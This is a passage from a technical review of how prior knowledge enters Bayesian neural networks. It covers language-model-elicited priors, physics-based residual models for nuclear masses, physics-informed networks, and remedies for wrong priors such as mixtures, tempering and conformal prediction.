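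Asking the same model repeatedly does little to improve a prior. Zou and Liu found that errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, different wordings and models from two companies. With a correlation of 0.95, averaging 20 answers reduces the error variance by only 5%, and in their tests the average was no closer to the truth than a single answer. Treating the answers as independent evidence is worse, because 20 answers of 6 ± 1 would produce a prior of 6 ± 0.22, which is far too narrow.

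### Knowledge or memory

Many of these tests use famous public datasets that the language models may have seen in training. If a model repeats coefficients estimated from the same dataset, its prior will look better in the test than it would on a new problem.

To test language models on data they were unlikely to have seen, Capstick and colleagues included the infection data, which are private, and *OpenEstimate* uses random combinations of conditions that are unlikely to appear in print. When Zou and Liu removed the names of the inputs, Claude Opus 4.7 returned a standard Gaussian every time, so its useful information had come from the names. Zou and Liu also collected 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, too recent for the language model to have seen. With 20 training sales, Gemini's prior reduced the error by 5.8% compared with the best conventional prior, but with 100 it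 had no advantage.

The model may still have memorized that larger houses cost more, but a prior should contain general knowledge of this kind. On three problems that Zou and Liu derived from formulas, the same model gave every relevant input the right sign and every irrelevant input a mean of exactly zero, though the sizes of the effects were less accurate.

### What carries over to neural networks

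The experiments with language models cover single quantities or the coefficients of small linear and logistic regressions. Capstick and colleagues name neural networks as a subject for future work.

Asking for a mean and standard deviation for each parameter will probably not work for neural networks. It already causes errors in regression, where a coefficient is the effect of one input with the others held fixed. Zou and Liu attribute much of the error to language models giving the effect of each input without holding the others fixed.

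Questions about outputs, the prior predictive check and the correction for overconfidence do carry over. The expected range of the outputs can set the amplitude of a Gaussian process, and best guesses of the outputs at particular inputs can serve as Nisonoff and colleagues' prior on function values. If the last layer has a zero-mean Gaussian prior, multiplying the prior standard deviations of its weights and biases by 2.44 is enough to widen the prior on the outputs by the same factor.

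When an expert estimates a function at several inputs, the errors are likely to be correlated. An expert who underestimates an alloy's strength at 100 degrees, for example, will probably underestimate it at 120 degrees too. If the expert estimates the strength at ten temperatures, each with a correctly stated uncertainty of ± 1, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.9, then the uncertainty in the average strength is ± 0.95. A prior that treats the ten errors as independent gives ± 0.32, which is three times too narrow even though each answer was calibrated.

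## Reports from scientific and engineering applications

Physicists and engineers who use Bayesian neural networks can often draw on tested theories, equations and simulators, which are firmer knowledge than an expert's best guess. They usually build this knowledge into the quantity that the network predicts, its inputs, its architecture or its training data, rather than into the prior on the weights, which remains a general-purpose Gaussian.

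### Nuclear masses

Astrophysicists need the masses of nuclei that no laboratory has measured, because these masses affect how stars produce heavy elements. Utama, Piekarewicz and Prosper (2015), in *Nuclear Mass Predictions for the Crustal Composition of Neutron Stars*, trained networks to predict the residual, which is the error of an existing physical model:

$$M_{\text{measured}}(Z,N) = M_{\text{model}}(Z,N) + f(Z,N,w) + \text{noise}$$

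Here $Z$ and $N$ are the numbers of protons and neutrons. If the weights have a zero-mean prior, the correction $f$ is zero on average before training, so the prior predictive distribution is centred on the physical model. The network then serves as a discrepancy term. Utama and colleagues report that the correction improved the predictions of existing models by about 40%.

*Nuclear mass predictions based on Bayesian neural network approach* (2018) added two inputs that describe known physics. One represents pairing, which binds nuclei more tightly when they have even numbers of protons and neutrons. The other represents shell effects, which make nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons unusually stable.

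Neufcourt, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian approach to model-based extrapolation of nuclear observables*, tested both the predictions and the uncertainty. They predicted the energy needed to remove two neutrons from a nucleus, training on 537 values known by 2003 and testing on 55 later values. Their network had 30 hidden units and zero-mean Gaussian weights, and they inferred the variances from the data. They compared it with a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel. The table gives the root mean squared test error, in thousands of electronvolts (keV), for nuclei with at least 20 protons. The shell inputs measure how far a nucleus is from the magic numbers.

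| Physical model | No correction | Gaussian process | Network | Network with shell inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkM* | 1,010 | 490 | 730 | 530 |
| DD-PC1 | 910 | 460 | 850 | 540 |
| SV-min | 490 | 320 | 500 | 430 |
| UNEDF1 | 490 | 340 | 530 | 320 |
| HFB-24 | 370 | 400 | 370 | 350 |

The shell inputs helped the network considerably, while the Gaussian process did about as well without them. But when the data also included lighter nuclei, the same inputs, though physically correct, raised the network's error for SV-min from 720 to 1,350 keV, far above the error with no correction.

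For most physical models, the intervals contained slightly more of the later measurements than they should have, but those for HFB-24 were too narrow. HFB-24's developers had already fitted it closely to most of the masses later used to train the network, so its residuals on them were small and a poor guide to its errors elsewhere.

The form of the prior mattered more far from the data. With the DD-PC1 model, the predicted limit beyond which tin cannot hold two more neutrons was 126 neutrons using the Gaussian process and 118 using the network. The Gaussian process correction returns to zero away from the data, whereas the network's tanh units level off at values that need not cancel, so its correction can stay nonzero. Two runs of the same network also gave noticeably different extrapolations, even with a million samples each.

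### Corrected error bars

In *Nuclear mass predictions with machine learning*, Niu and Liang (2022) combined networks that correct eight physical models. The root mean squared error was 84 keV on the training nuclei and 170 keV on newly measured ones, compared with 691 and 718 keV for two leading physical models without networks.

The combined uncertainties were too small, so Niu and Liang multiplied them by 2.1. If the errors are Gaussian, an uncorrected 95% interval would have contained the true mass only about 65% of the time. One likely cause is the formula for combining the eight predictions, which treats their errors as independent. Under that assumption, combining eight equally uncertain predictions gives a standard deviation $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.8$ times smaller than that of a single prediction. A correlation of about 0.5 between the errors would make this combined standard deviation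 too small by a factor of 2.1.

They also tested extrapolation by treating one physical model's masses as the truth and giving the networks only the other seven models. The stated uncertainty grew by about 50 keV with each step away from the known nuclei, in line with the actual errors. The test is useful where measurements are impossible, but real nuclei may differ from all eight models in ways the models do not differ from each other.

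Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Nanosecond-Scale Proton Emission from Triaxially Deformed Lu-148*, applied residual learning to lutetium-148, a nucleus that nobody had measured. Its half-life depends very strongly on the energy released when it emits a proton. They used 3,056 nuclei, five physical models and a Gaussian weight prior with standard deviation 0.1. The error was 156 keV on the training set and 182 keV on the test set. For lutetium-148, they stated an uncertainty of 89 keV, compared with 411 keV from Niu and Liang's model. The smaller uncertainty narrowed the predicted half-life range from 0.2–640 nanoseconds to about 70–620 nanoseconds.

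The narrower range is hard to verify because it includes a correction factor of 1.58, which Zeng and colleagues calculated from lutetium isotopes alone, most of which were presumably in the training set. The width of the weight prior also doesn't show how strongly the prior affected training, because the training loss gave the divergence from the prior a weight of 0.01 relative to the mean squared error. With about 2,400 training nuclei and Gaussian noise, Bayes' rule would give a weight of $2/2{,}400 \approx 0.0008$. The loss therefore weighted the prior as if there were only about a twelfth as much data.

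Even tests on newly measured nuclei are fairly easy. *Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the nuclei added in the 2020 tables are only one or two neutrons away from its training set. It also makes predictions up to 40 neutrons beyond the last measured isotope, but can compare those predictions only with another theoretical model.

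### Equations in physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network includes a physical equation in its training. Suppose $u$ is a quantity that people can measure, such as the time a seismic wave takes to arrive, and $m$ is an unknown property, such as the speed of waves underground. One network represents $u$ and another represents $m$. The equation linking them has the form $F(u,m)=0$, and the networks can check it at any point without a measurement there. In a Bayesian version, the posterior for all the weights can be written as

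$$p(w\mid D)\propto p(w)\,\prod_i \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(u(x_i)-u_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,\prod_j \exp\!\Big(-\frac{F(u,m)(x_j)^2}{2\tau^2}\Big)$$

The first product is the likelihood of the measurements $u_i$. The second works like Sam and colleagues' rule penalties. Here the rule is $F=0$ at each chosen point $x_j$, and $\tau$ is the allowed error. The second product could therefore equally count as part of the prior.

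The equation alone rarely determines $m$ where there are no measurements, so the estimate there depends on the rest of the prior. Agata and Okazaki (2026) show this with simulated seismic waves in *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks*. They enforce the equation by solving it again for each candidate $m$, so only the network for $m$ needs a prior.

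In the test, the true speed was 1 km/s along a line 1.2 km long. The data were 40 travel times measured within two groups of stations, and no wave crossed the 0.4 km gap between the groups. The function-space prior was a Gaussian process with mean 1 km/s and standard deviation 0.1 km/s. Uncertainty about the speed in the gap should therefore be fairly close to the prior's 0.1 km/s.

With an independent Gaussian prior on the weights, the predicted uncertainty in the data gap stayed below 0.05 km/s for weight standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.7. At 0.8, the solution diverged everywhere, even where there were data. Tuning the width of the prior therefore did not raise the uncertainty specifically where data were missing.

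Agata and Okazaki then tried two ways of using the Gaussian process prior. One tunes the weight prior to match it, as Tran and colleagues did, and the other updates function values directly with a particle method. The table shows the distance between each method's posterior and a nearly exact reference (lower is better) for two length scales of the Gaussian process.

| Method | Length scale 0.075 km | Length scale 0.15 km |
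|---|---|---|
| Independent weight prior, best width | 0.216 | 0.211 |
| Same, with matched wave inputs | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Weight prior tuned to the Gaussian process | 0.123 | 0.144 |
| Direct update of function values | 0.068 | 0.066 |

The matched wave inputs are sines and cosines of position, with frequencies chosen to suit the length scale. With these inputs, the plain weight prior achieved much of the benefit of a tuned one, so part of the domain knowledge can be encoded in the inputs.

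In a second simulated problem, the network used pressure measurements to infer how easily fluid flows through a material. When all the measurements came from the lower half of the material, uncertainty was much larger in the upper half, as it should be. There was no reference posterior for this problem.

Both problems used artificial data, and in the seismic test the prior mean equaled the true speed. The distances in the table measure how accurately each method computes the posterior for a given prior. They do not show what would happen if the prior were wrong.

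### Air flow and the early universe

Engineers often simulate air flow with averaged equations that approximate the effects of turbulence, but these work poorly where the flow separates from a surface. *Physics-guided Bayesian neural networks for zonal corrections and uncertainty quantification* trains a network to correct them, using 2,556 samples from detailed data on flow over a hill and a step. The form of the network's inputs and outputs does not depend on the observer's frame of reference, and a physical criterion restricts the corrections to zones of strong shear.

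On hills of other shapes, the corrections improved the predicted velocities but overpredicted turbulent energy in places. The paper plots its errors and uncertainty bands but gives no coverage figures. Its weight prior contains no physics, because training adjusts the prior's mean and width, and the paper does not compare it with a fixed prior. Most of the stated uncertainty was aleatoric. The paper attributes this to sparse training data, but by its own definition more data cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

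In cosmology, most of the domain knowledge comes from simulations. *Bayesian Inference of Primordial Magnetic Field Parameters from CMB* (Pinto Castro, Hortúa and colleagues, 2025) estimated five properties of the universe from 4,933 simulated maps of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light that telescopes can observe. The network used an architecture designed for data on a sphere. Its estimates explained 99% of the variation in the strength of early magnetic fields and 98% in the density of ordinary matter, but only 63% in the size of the initial density fluctuations.

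The intervals were clearly too narrow for the two best-predicted properties and about right or slightly too wide for the worst-predicted one. Noise may explain this, since it can hide errors in the epistemic uncertainty of a hard-to-predict property.

Pinto Castro and colleagues corrected the intervals after training, either by multiplying every predicted variance by a constant or by using a Gaussian process to make a more flexible adjustment. Both methods brought the stated and observed frequencies closer together. The good final calibration is therefore not evidence for the weight prior, which the paper does not specify. Likewise, the calibration of the nuclear uncertainties after they were multiplied by 2.1 or 1.58 is not evidence for the weight prior used there.

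The simulations also impose an easily overlooked prior on magnetic field strength. Every simulated universe had a field between 5 and 15 nanogauss, so the network was never trained on a universe without one. Recalibrating on more maps from the same range would not show how the network behaves outside it.

### What a successful application can show

These studies show that the methods work on demanding problems, sometimes with large gains. Halving the error of a nuclear model, for example, is useful to astrophysicists whatever caused the improvement. But the studies provide much less evidence about the effect of priors, because a new application usually changes the inputs, architecture, training data and inference method together. The tests of SIMPEL on a model car and the tests of genetic prediction isolated the effect of the added knowledge better, because they included networks without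 it.

The applications also rarely set out to test the effect of incorrect domain knowledge. The nearest example is HFB-24, which looked more reliable than it was because it fit known masses closely. Neufcourt and colleagues discovered this only because later measurements were available. Most of the other studies have no comparable data from outside their training conditions.

Few teams report their failed attempts, either. Pinto Castro and colleagues do, explaining that their original architecture worked for one property but failed for two or more, and that they chose their two final types of simulation because these had the best preliminary scores. Other teams probably make similar choices without reporting them, so new users can expect smaller gains than the published ones.

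### A prior width that hardly mattered

In particle physics, varying the prior had almost no effect. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Don't Flow*, studied networks that learn the probabilities of different particle collisions and can then generate simulated ones. They first used a toy problem with two inputs and a known answer. They gave every weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and varied its standard deviation from 0.01 to 1,000. The stated uncertainty stayed about the same across this range.

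One reason is probably the amount of data. The standard toy set-up had 300,000 training points and 21,430 weights. The following calculation shows how much the amount of data can matter for the alloy, giving the posterior standard deviation of its strength when the measurement noise has standard deviation 2.

| Measurements | Prior sd 0.1 | Prior sd 1 | Prior sd 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
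| 4 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the prior's width depending on how much data they have. It would seem irrelevant to someone with 10,000 measurements but would seem to determine everything if there were none. Both can be true of a single network, because some inputs lie among thousands of training points and others lie far from any. The seismic network, for example, had data near the stations and none in the gap.

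Butter and colleagues found signs of the same dependence in a harder problem: collisions that produce pairs of top quarks, each described by 16 numbers. They trained two networks, with 1.3 million and 6.4 million weights. With few training events, the larger network gave larger uncertainties. They attribute this to weights that the data hardly constrain, which fall back to their prior width. At around 100,000 events, the two networks' uncertainties fell at the same rate, although both still had far more weights than events. They tested different prior widths only on the toy problem.

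The Bayesian network's uncertainty also covers only the error that comes from limited training data. In the toy problem it fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training points. This is the expected rate, although the right rate alone does not establish calibration. When Butter and colleagues added noise of up to 10% to the training target, the network's uncertainty did not follow the noise level. A separate network trained to estimate such errors tracked the noise level closely.

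The inference method may also have hidden some of the prior's influence. Butter and colleagues approximated the posterior with a Gaussian for each weight, and this kind of approximation can be insensitive to the prior even when the exact posterior is not. In the earlier example with two weights and 100 observations at the input $(1,1)$, let the prior variance of each weight be $v$. For the unfamiliar input $(1,-1)$, the variances of the prediction are

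$$\text{exact: } 2v, \qquad \text{mean-field: } \frac{2}{100 + 1/v}$$

Raising $v$ from 1 to 100 increases the exact variance from 2 to 200, while the mean-field variance stays at 0.02. A researcher using mean-field inference would conclude that the prior's width makes no difference, even for an input the data provide no information about.

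## Tests with wrong priors, and ways to detect and limit the damage

Researchers seldom test a network with a prior they know to be wrong. *Euler operators for mis-specified physics-informed neural networks* points out that tests of physics-informed networks have mostly used problems in which the equation and the data agree. The few tests that use wrong priors measure prediction error or reward more often than coverage. Most methods for detecting a wrong prior or limiting its effects come from general statistics, and several work less well in networks than in the alloy example.

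### Networks with a wrong equation

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs*, simulated a quantity $u$ that follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = f(t) + 1.5\,u(1-u)$$

They took 40 noisy measurements each of $u$ and the source $f$, and asked their model to recover the last term, the unmeasured reaction. One version used the right formula with an unknown coefficient. Another used a multiple of $\cos(u)$, which is wrong for any coefficient. A third started from $0.2\cos(u)$ and added a learned correction as a discrepancy term. Their model, which is related to a Bayesian neural network, feeds random draws from a Gaussian process through a trained network. They also tried the correction with an ordinary Bayesian neural network.

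| Equation in the model | Relative error in $u$ | Relative error in the reaction | Uncertainty bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.2% | 0.6% | Contain the errors |
| Wrong | 2.4% | 36% | Unreliable |
| Wrong, with correction | 1.6% | 7.2% | Contain the errors |
| Wrong, with correction, Bayesian network | 1.1% | 11% | Reliable |

The wrong equation doubled the error in $u$ but multiplied the error in the reaction by nearly 60. Someone who tested the model only on new measurements of $u$ would have missed most of the damage. The correction made the bands trustworthy again, though they were wider than with the right equation. Zhou and colleagues did not add the correction to the right equation, so the experiment does not show how much it would worsen the results there.

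They judged the bands from plots and gave no coverage percentages. *Deterministic and statistical calibration of constitutive models from full-field data (2024)* recommends measuring coverage over many datasets with known parameters, because a simplified physical model can invalidate the stated uncertainty. Standard Bayesian physics-informed networks are vulnerable to this problem because, according to *A Statistician's Overview of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Data (2025)*, they have no explicit term for model error, and the small deviation they allow from the equation covers only minor discrepancies.

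For learned priors, the closest equivalents to such a test are two accidental results. Pretraining helped little with labelling street scenes, and TabPFN v2.5 did badly on the Griewank function. Neither result shows how often intervals from a badly mismatched prior would miss the true value.

### Decisions under a wrong prior

A wrong prior can also lead to bad decisions. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the action it chose. A news site picking articles for a new visitor faces this problem. One common method, Thompson sampling, draws one set of average rewards from the posterior, takes the action that is best under that draw, and updates the posterior with the result.

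Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, calculated how much reward a wrong prior can cost. Let $H$ be the number of decisions, $B$ the largest possible difference between two actions' average rewards, and $\epsilon$ the total variation distance between the true prior and the one in use. The expected loss is at most

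$$2H^2\epsilon B$$

The proof shows that the wrong prior changes the action probabilities at each decision by at most $2\epsilon$ on average, so the chance that the two learners' histories differ over $H$ decisions is at most $2H\epsilon$. If they do differ, the loss is at most $HB$. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed priors for which the loss grows as $H^2\epsilon$, so no general bound can be much better.

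The result is reassuring only for priors that are nearly right. With ten decisions and $B = 1$, a distance of 0.01 reduces reward by at most 2 units. At a distance of 0.05, the bound is 10 units, which is the largest loss possible with any prior. The alloy priors 6 ± 1 and 10 ± 1 are much further apart, at a distance of 0.95. Over very many decisions, a prior that gives the truth even a little probability will eventually lead to good choices, but a site that gets ten chances before the visitor leaves cannot rely on that.

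In one of their simulations, the learner made ten decisions, each time choosing from six actions in two groups of three. Rewards were strongly correlated within each group. Thompson sampling with a standard Gaussian prior, which ignores the correlations, did clearly worse than with the true prior. Learning the prior means from earlier episodes closed part of the gap. Learning the correlations as well brought the reward close to that of the true prior, but took about 5,000 episodes. The correlations mattered because they determine what one observation reveals about everything else, which is the same reason Wilson and Izmailov gave for networks.

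### Priors in deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning trains a network to predict the total future reward of each action, for example in a video game. van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, studied a Bayesian version that explores by Thompson sampling. They first trained ordinary networks on 18 tasks and found that the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and that a Laplace distribution fitted them much better.

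They then trained Bayesian agents on four simplified Atari games. With a Gaussian prior, the agents scored higher at lower temperatures, even in the game for which the researchers had tuned the settings at $T = 1$. The researchers used no data augmentation, so it cannot explain this cold posterior effect. Switching to a Laplace prior with the same standard deviation raised the scores at $T = 1$. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks raised them further and almost closed the gap to the cold posterior in three games. At $T = 0$, where the agent uses only posterior peaks, the prior made little difference.

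The likelihood was also wrong because it assumed Gaussian prediction errors, which statistical tests rejected in every task. Replacing it with the error distribution of an already trained agent made $T = 1$ better than $T = 0$ in most games, but both scored well below the agents with only a better prior. One likely reason is that the more realistic likelihood has a sharp peak, which makes training difficult.

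These experiments suggest that the Gaussian prior hurt the agents' performance. They provide less evidence about whether it was wrong in the sense of the alloy example. The weights of trained networks also depend on the training method, so their distribution is not necessarily the right prior. The study measured scores, not coverage, and an agent with poor uncertainty estimates can still score well if those estimates happen to lead it to explore the right actions.

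### A wrong prior with measured coverage

Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, measured coverage, though for a linear model. They predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements, using either a reasonable prior for the noise level or one concentrated near zero. They split the patients into training and test groups 50 times and aimed for 80% coverage.

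| Prior for the noise | Coverage, Bayesian | Length, Bayesian | Coverage, conformal | Length, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 80.6% | 1.84 | 80.8% | 1.87 |
| Far too small | 56.3% | 1.14 | 80.9% | 1.87 |

About 300 training patients were not enough to override the wrong prior. The Bayesian intervals imply a noise standard deviation of about 0.44 under the wrong prior, compared with 0.72 under the reasonable one. The wrong prior had a scale of 0.02, so 0.72 is 36 scale units from zero, where a Gaussian has almost no probability. Fong and Holmes did not report the error of the average predictions.

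This is the only one of these tests with coverage figures, and its false belief was about the noise rather than the function. How far coverage falls when a neural network is given false domain knowledge has so far been mostly calculated rather than measured.

### Comparing the data with what the prior expected

In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed checking a model by comparing the data with its prior predictive distribution. Under the engineer's prior of 6 ± 1, the average of four measurements should have mean 6 and variance $\tau^2 + s^2 = 2$. If the measurements average 10, the discrepancy is

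$$z = \frac{\bar y - m}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}} = \frac{10-6}{\sqrt 2} = 2.83$$

A gap at least this large has a probability of about 0.005 if the prior is right. The posterior of 8 ± 0.71 does not show how unlikely the gap is.

A surprising dataset can also mean that the likelihood is wrong. Suppose the four measurements are 0, 4, 8 and 12. Their average is 6, which matches the prior mean, but they scatter far more than expected from noise with standard deviation 2 ($p \approx 0.0002$). In 2006 Evans and Moshonov proposed checking the prior using only the part of the data that carries information about the unknown quantity. Here that part is the average, so the scatter can be used separately to check the likelihood.

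The same idea works for a network:

1. Draw many weight vectors from the prior.
2. For each one, simulate outputs at the training inputs, including noise.
3. Summarise each simulated dataset by a number that relates to the belief, such as the spread of the outputs or the average change between neighbouring inputs.
4. See where the real dataset falls among the simulated ones.

This check can also reveal priors that are much too wide. Under the standard prior for the ReLU network with four hidden layers of 50 units, only about one draw in several hundred gives an output between −1 and 1 at a given input, so real data scaled to unit variance would be very unusual under this prior.

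How often would the check warn the engineer? The table uses a threshold of $p < 0.05$ and a true strength of 10.

| Prior | Measurements | Chance of a warning | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ± 1 | 100 | nearly 100% | 88% |
| 6 ± 1 | 4 | 89% | 11% |
| 6 ± 1 | 1 | 42% | under 0.1% |
| 6 ± 2 | 4 | 35% | 88% |
| 8.3 ± 1 | 4 | 14% | 86% |

A wrong prior does the most harm when there is only one measurement, but the check usually fails to detect it in that case. In a network, regions without data are like an alloy with no measurements, so no check against the data can test the prior there.

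When the prior is right, the check gives a false alarm in 5% of problems on average. Dropping the prior after every alarm raises coverage from 11% to 87% for the prior of 6 ± 1, but lowers it from 86% to 83% for the prior of 8.3 ± 1, because the rule tends to discard that prior when the measurements happen to be too high.

### Choosing a prior by its evidence

Researchers can also compare several priors by their evidence, or marginal likelihood. If the measurements average 10, the evidence is 0.0052 for the prior 6 ± 1 and 0.037 for 6 ± 10, so the wide prior has about seven times as much evidence. If they average 6, the narrow prior has about seven times as much. Choosing the prior with more evidence rarely rejects a good narrow prior; when the true strength is 6, it picks the wide one only about once in 200 times.

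However, the result depends on how wide the vague alternative is. A prior of 6 ± 1,000 gives almost the same posterior as 6 ± 10, but its evidence is only 0.0004. The evidence for the wrong prior of 6 ± 1 is 13 times higher. Spreading a prior over values that did not occur lowers its evidence, even if those values have no effect on the final prediction.

Evidence also depends only on the observed data, so it can favour a prior that extrapolates badly. In the earlier yearly-cycle example, the periodic kernel whose period was a week too long gave confident but wrong forecasts. By a rough calculation, the evidence from the 48 measurements still favours this kernel over the cautious squared exponential kernel by a factor of more than a million. The periodic kernel fits the observed cycles almost perfectly with far fewer adjustable features.

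In networks, the evidence is also hard to compute. Graczyk and Witkowski (2023), in *Bayesian Reasoning for Physics Informed Neural Networks*, estimated it with a Laplace approximation and used the estimate to set how strongly a physical equation counts relative to the data. Such a method could in principle reduce the influence of a wrong equation, but their tests used correct ones, the standard equations for heat, waves and fluid flow. Their estimate also covers only one peak of the posterior. Even exact evidence would not settle every choice, since Fisher and Marzouk constructed weight settings that had identical evidence but gave different predictions.

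### Mixture and heavy-tailed priors

Instead of choosing one prior, the engineer can combine them. Suppose the engineer gives the expert's prior of 6 ± 1 a weight of 80% and a wide prior of 6 ± 10 a weight of 20%, in case the expert is mistaken. Bayes' rule then works in three steps:

1. Multiply each weight by the prior's evidence. If the measurements average 10, this gives $0.8 \times 0.00517 = 0.0041$ and $0.2 \times 0.0367 = 0.0073$.
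2. Divide by the total. The wide prior now has 64% of the weight.
3. Average the two posteriors with the new weights. Their means are 8.00 and 9.96, so the combined mean is $0.36 \times 8.00 + 0.64 \times 9.96 = 9.25$.

| Average of the measurements | Weight on the wide prior | Posterior mean | Posterior sd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 6.0 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 9% | 7.1 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 64% | 9.25 | 1.30 |
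| 12 | 99.6% | 11.9 | 1.01 |

The mixture prior, unlike a single Gaussian, responds to conflict between the expert's opinion and the data. When it is unclear which of the two is misleading, the posterior standard deviation rises to 1.30, compared with 1.00 without any prior. When the conflict is extreme, the expert's opinion has almost no influence.

A heavy-tailed prior has a similar effect without a separate wide component. The pull of a prior on the estimate is the slope of its log density. At a distance $d$ from the centre, the pull of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 is $d$, so it keeps growing. The pull of a Cauchy distribution with scale 1 is

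$$\frac{2d}{1+d^2}$$

The Gaussian and Cauchy priors have equal pull at $d = 1$. At $d = 4$ the Gaussian's pull is 4 and the Cauchy's is 0.47, and at $d = 10$ they are 10 and 0.20. Data that strongly contradict a Cauchy prior can therefore override it.

In a network, the heavy tail has to apply to the expert's belief about outputs, because a heavy-tailed prior on weights allows a few weights to be very large but does not allow for that belief being wrong. Nisonoff and colleagues' prior on function values could use a mixture directly. For kernels, the engineer could mix the expert's kernel with a more flexible one, but the mixture weights would again depend on evidence, so the mixture would protect only against errors that show up in the data already observed. In the example of the yearly cycle, the error appears only later, and the mixture would keep nearly all its weight on the kernel with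 the wrong period.

### Weakening the prior or the likelihood

A simpler protection is to raise the prior to a power $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the precision by $\delta$, so with $\delta = 1/4$ the prior of 6 ± 1 becomes 6 ± 2 and counts as one measurement instead of four. The next table compares the remedies for four measurements and a true strength of 10, where error means root mean squared error.

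| Treatment of the expert's prior | Error, prior mean 6 | Coverage, prior mean 6 | Error, prior mean 10 | Coverage, prior mean 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used as stated | 2.06 | 11% | 0.50 | 99% |
| Dropped after a warning | 1.25 | 87% | 0.54 | 99% |
| Mixed with a wide prior | 1.50 | 85% | 0.54 | 99% |
| Raised to the power 1/4 | 1.13 | 88% | 0.80 | 97% |
| Not used | 1.00 | 95% | 1.00 | 95% |

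When the expert is right, weakening the prior performs much worse than the mixture, because it always discards three quarters of the expert's information. The weakened prior gives a smaller error than the mixture when the expert is wrong by 4, but the mixture is better for larger mistakes. If the true strength were 14 and the expert still said 6, the weakened prior would give 58% coverage and an error of 1.79, while the mixture would do about as well as using no prior.

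Sam and colleagues warn that a misspecified prior can draw the posterior towards poor regions of weight space. Their method lets users weaken a rule by raising the allowed error $\tau$, and as $\tau$ goes to infinity, the prior returns to the standard Gaussian. Choosing $\tau$ on validation data is safest when those data resemble the cases the model will later be used on.

For other priors, taking a power may not weaken the belief that matters. Raising a Gaussian process prior to the power $\delta$ multiplies its kernel by $1/\delta$. The function can then vary more around its mean, but its correlations stay the same, so a prior that required the function to repeat every 1.02 years still requires it. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, taking a power can even make an untrained classifier more confident, as in the example of the patients.

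Raising the likelihood to a power below 1 helps if the model assumes too little noise or treats related observations as independent. It does harm if the prior is wrong, because it gives the data less influence. At a power of 1/4, the engineer's four measurements count as one, the expected posterior mean moves from 8 back to 6.8, and coverage falls from 11% to practically zero. If the prior and likelihood are both right, this power discards three quarters of the information in the data. With large samples, the choice of power may matter little for predictions. Van der Vaart and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by McLatchie and colleagues that, under certain conditions, it then has no effect on predictive performance.

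### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the prior alone and adjusts the final intervals using observed errors. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, describe the common split version, which they apply to networks that predict the forces between atoms:

1. Set aside $n$ calibration cases and train the network on the rest, with any prior.
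2. For each calibration case, divide the size of the prediction error by the stated standard deviation. This is the case's score.
3. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $1-\alpha$ is the desired coverage.
4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus $q$ times its stated standard deviation.

If the stated standard deviations are half the correct size, $q$ will be about 3.9 for 95% intervals instead of the usual 1.96, which corrects the error.

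The method needs the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$ scores, so it exceeds $q$ with probability at most $\alpha$. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the average coverage over possible calibration sets is between 90% and 91%, whatever the prior. The coverage for a particular set typically differs from this average by about 3 percentage points.

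Setting cases aside leaves less data for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by adding each possible outcome to the training data in turn, refitting the model, and keeping the outcomes that fit about as well as the observed ones. Refitting a network for every possible outcome would usually take too much computation. Fong and Holmes instead reweight the existing posterior samples according to how well each predicts the outcome being tried. In their diabetes test, this took 0.70 seconds per run, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary Bayesian intervals. They leave open how well the method works when the posterior samples are themselves approximate, as they are in most networks.

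When the prior was right, the conformal intervals were only slightly longer than the Bayesian ones, at 1.87 against 1.84. Both were shorter than the 1.95 from a split method without a Bayesian model, so a good prior remains useful. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) discusses a proof by Hoff that, under certain conditions, full conformal prediction based on the Bayesian predictive distribution gives the smallest prediction sets on average over the prior, among methods with at least the same coverage. A wrong prior then makes the sets larger instead of reducing their coverage. Fong and Holmes also suggest comparing the Bayesian and conformal intervals as an informal check of the model. With the wrong noise prior, the difference between their lengths, 1.14 and 1.87, would have been a clear warning.

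Correcting coverage can make predictions less useful. In a second test by Fong and Holmes, a model classified breast tumours as benign or malignant, again with a coverage target of 80%. The Bayesian sets contained the right answer 99% of the time and had 1.06 labels on average. Conformal prediction lowered coverage to 81%, partly by returning an empty set for at least 19% of the patients, which would not help a doctor.

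### Where the conformal guarantee stops

Average coverage can hide large failures within groups. Fong and Holmes simulated five groups with different amounts of noise and fitted a model that assumed equal noise. The Bayesian intervals had 83% coverage overall, close to the 80% target, but 52% in the noisiest group and 100% in the least noisy. Calibrating each group separately gave coverage between 79% and 84% in every group. When the noise was equal, the separately calibrated intervals were 13% longer than the Bayesian ones, because each group had only ten observations for calibration.

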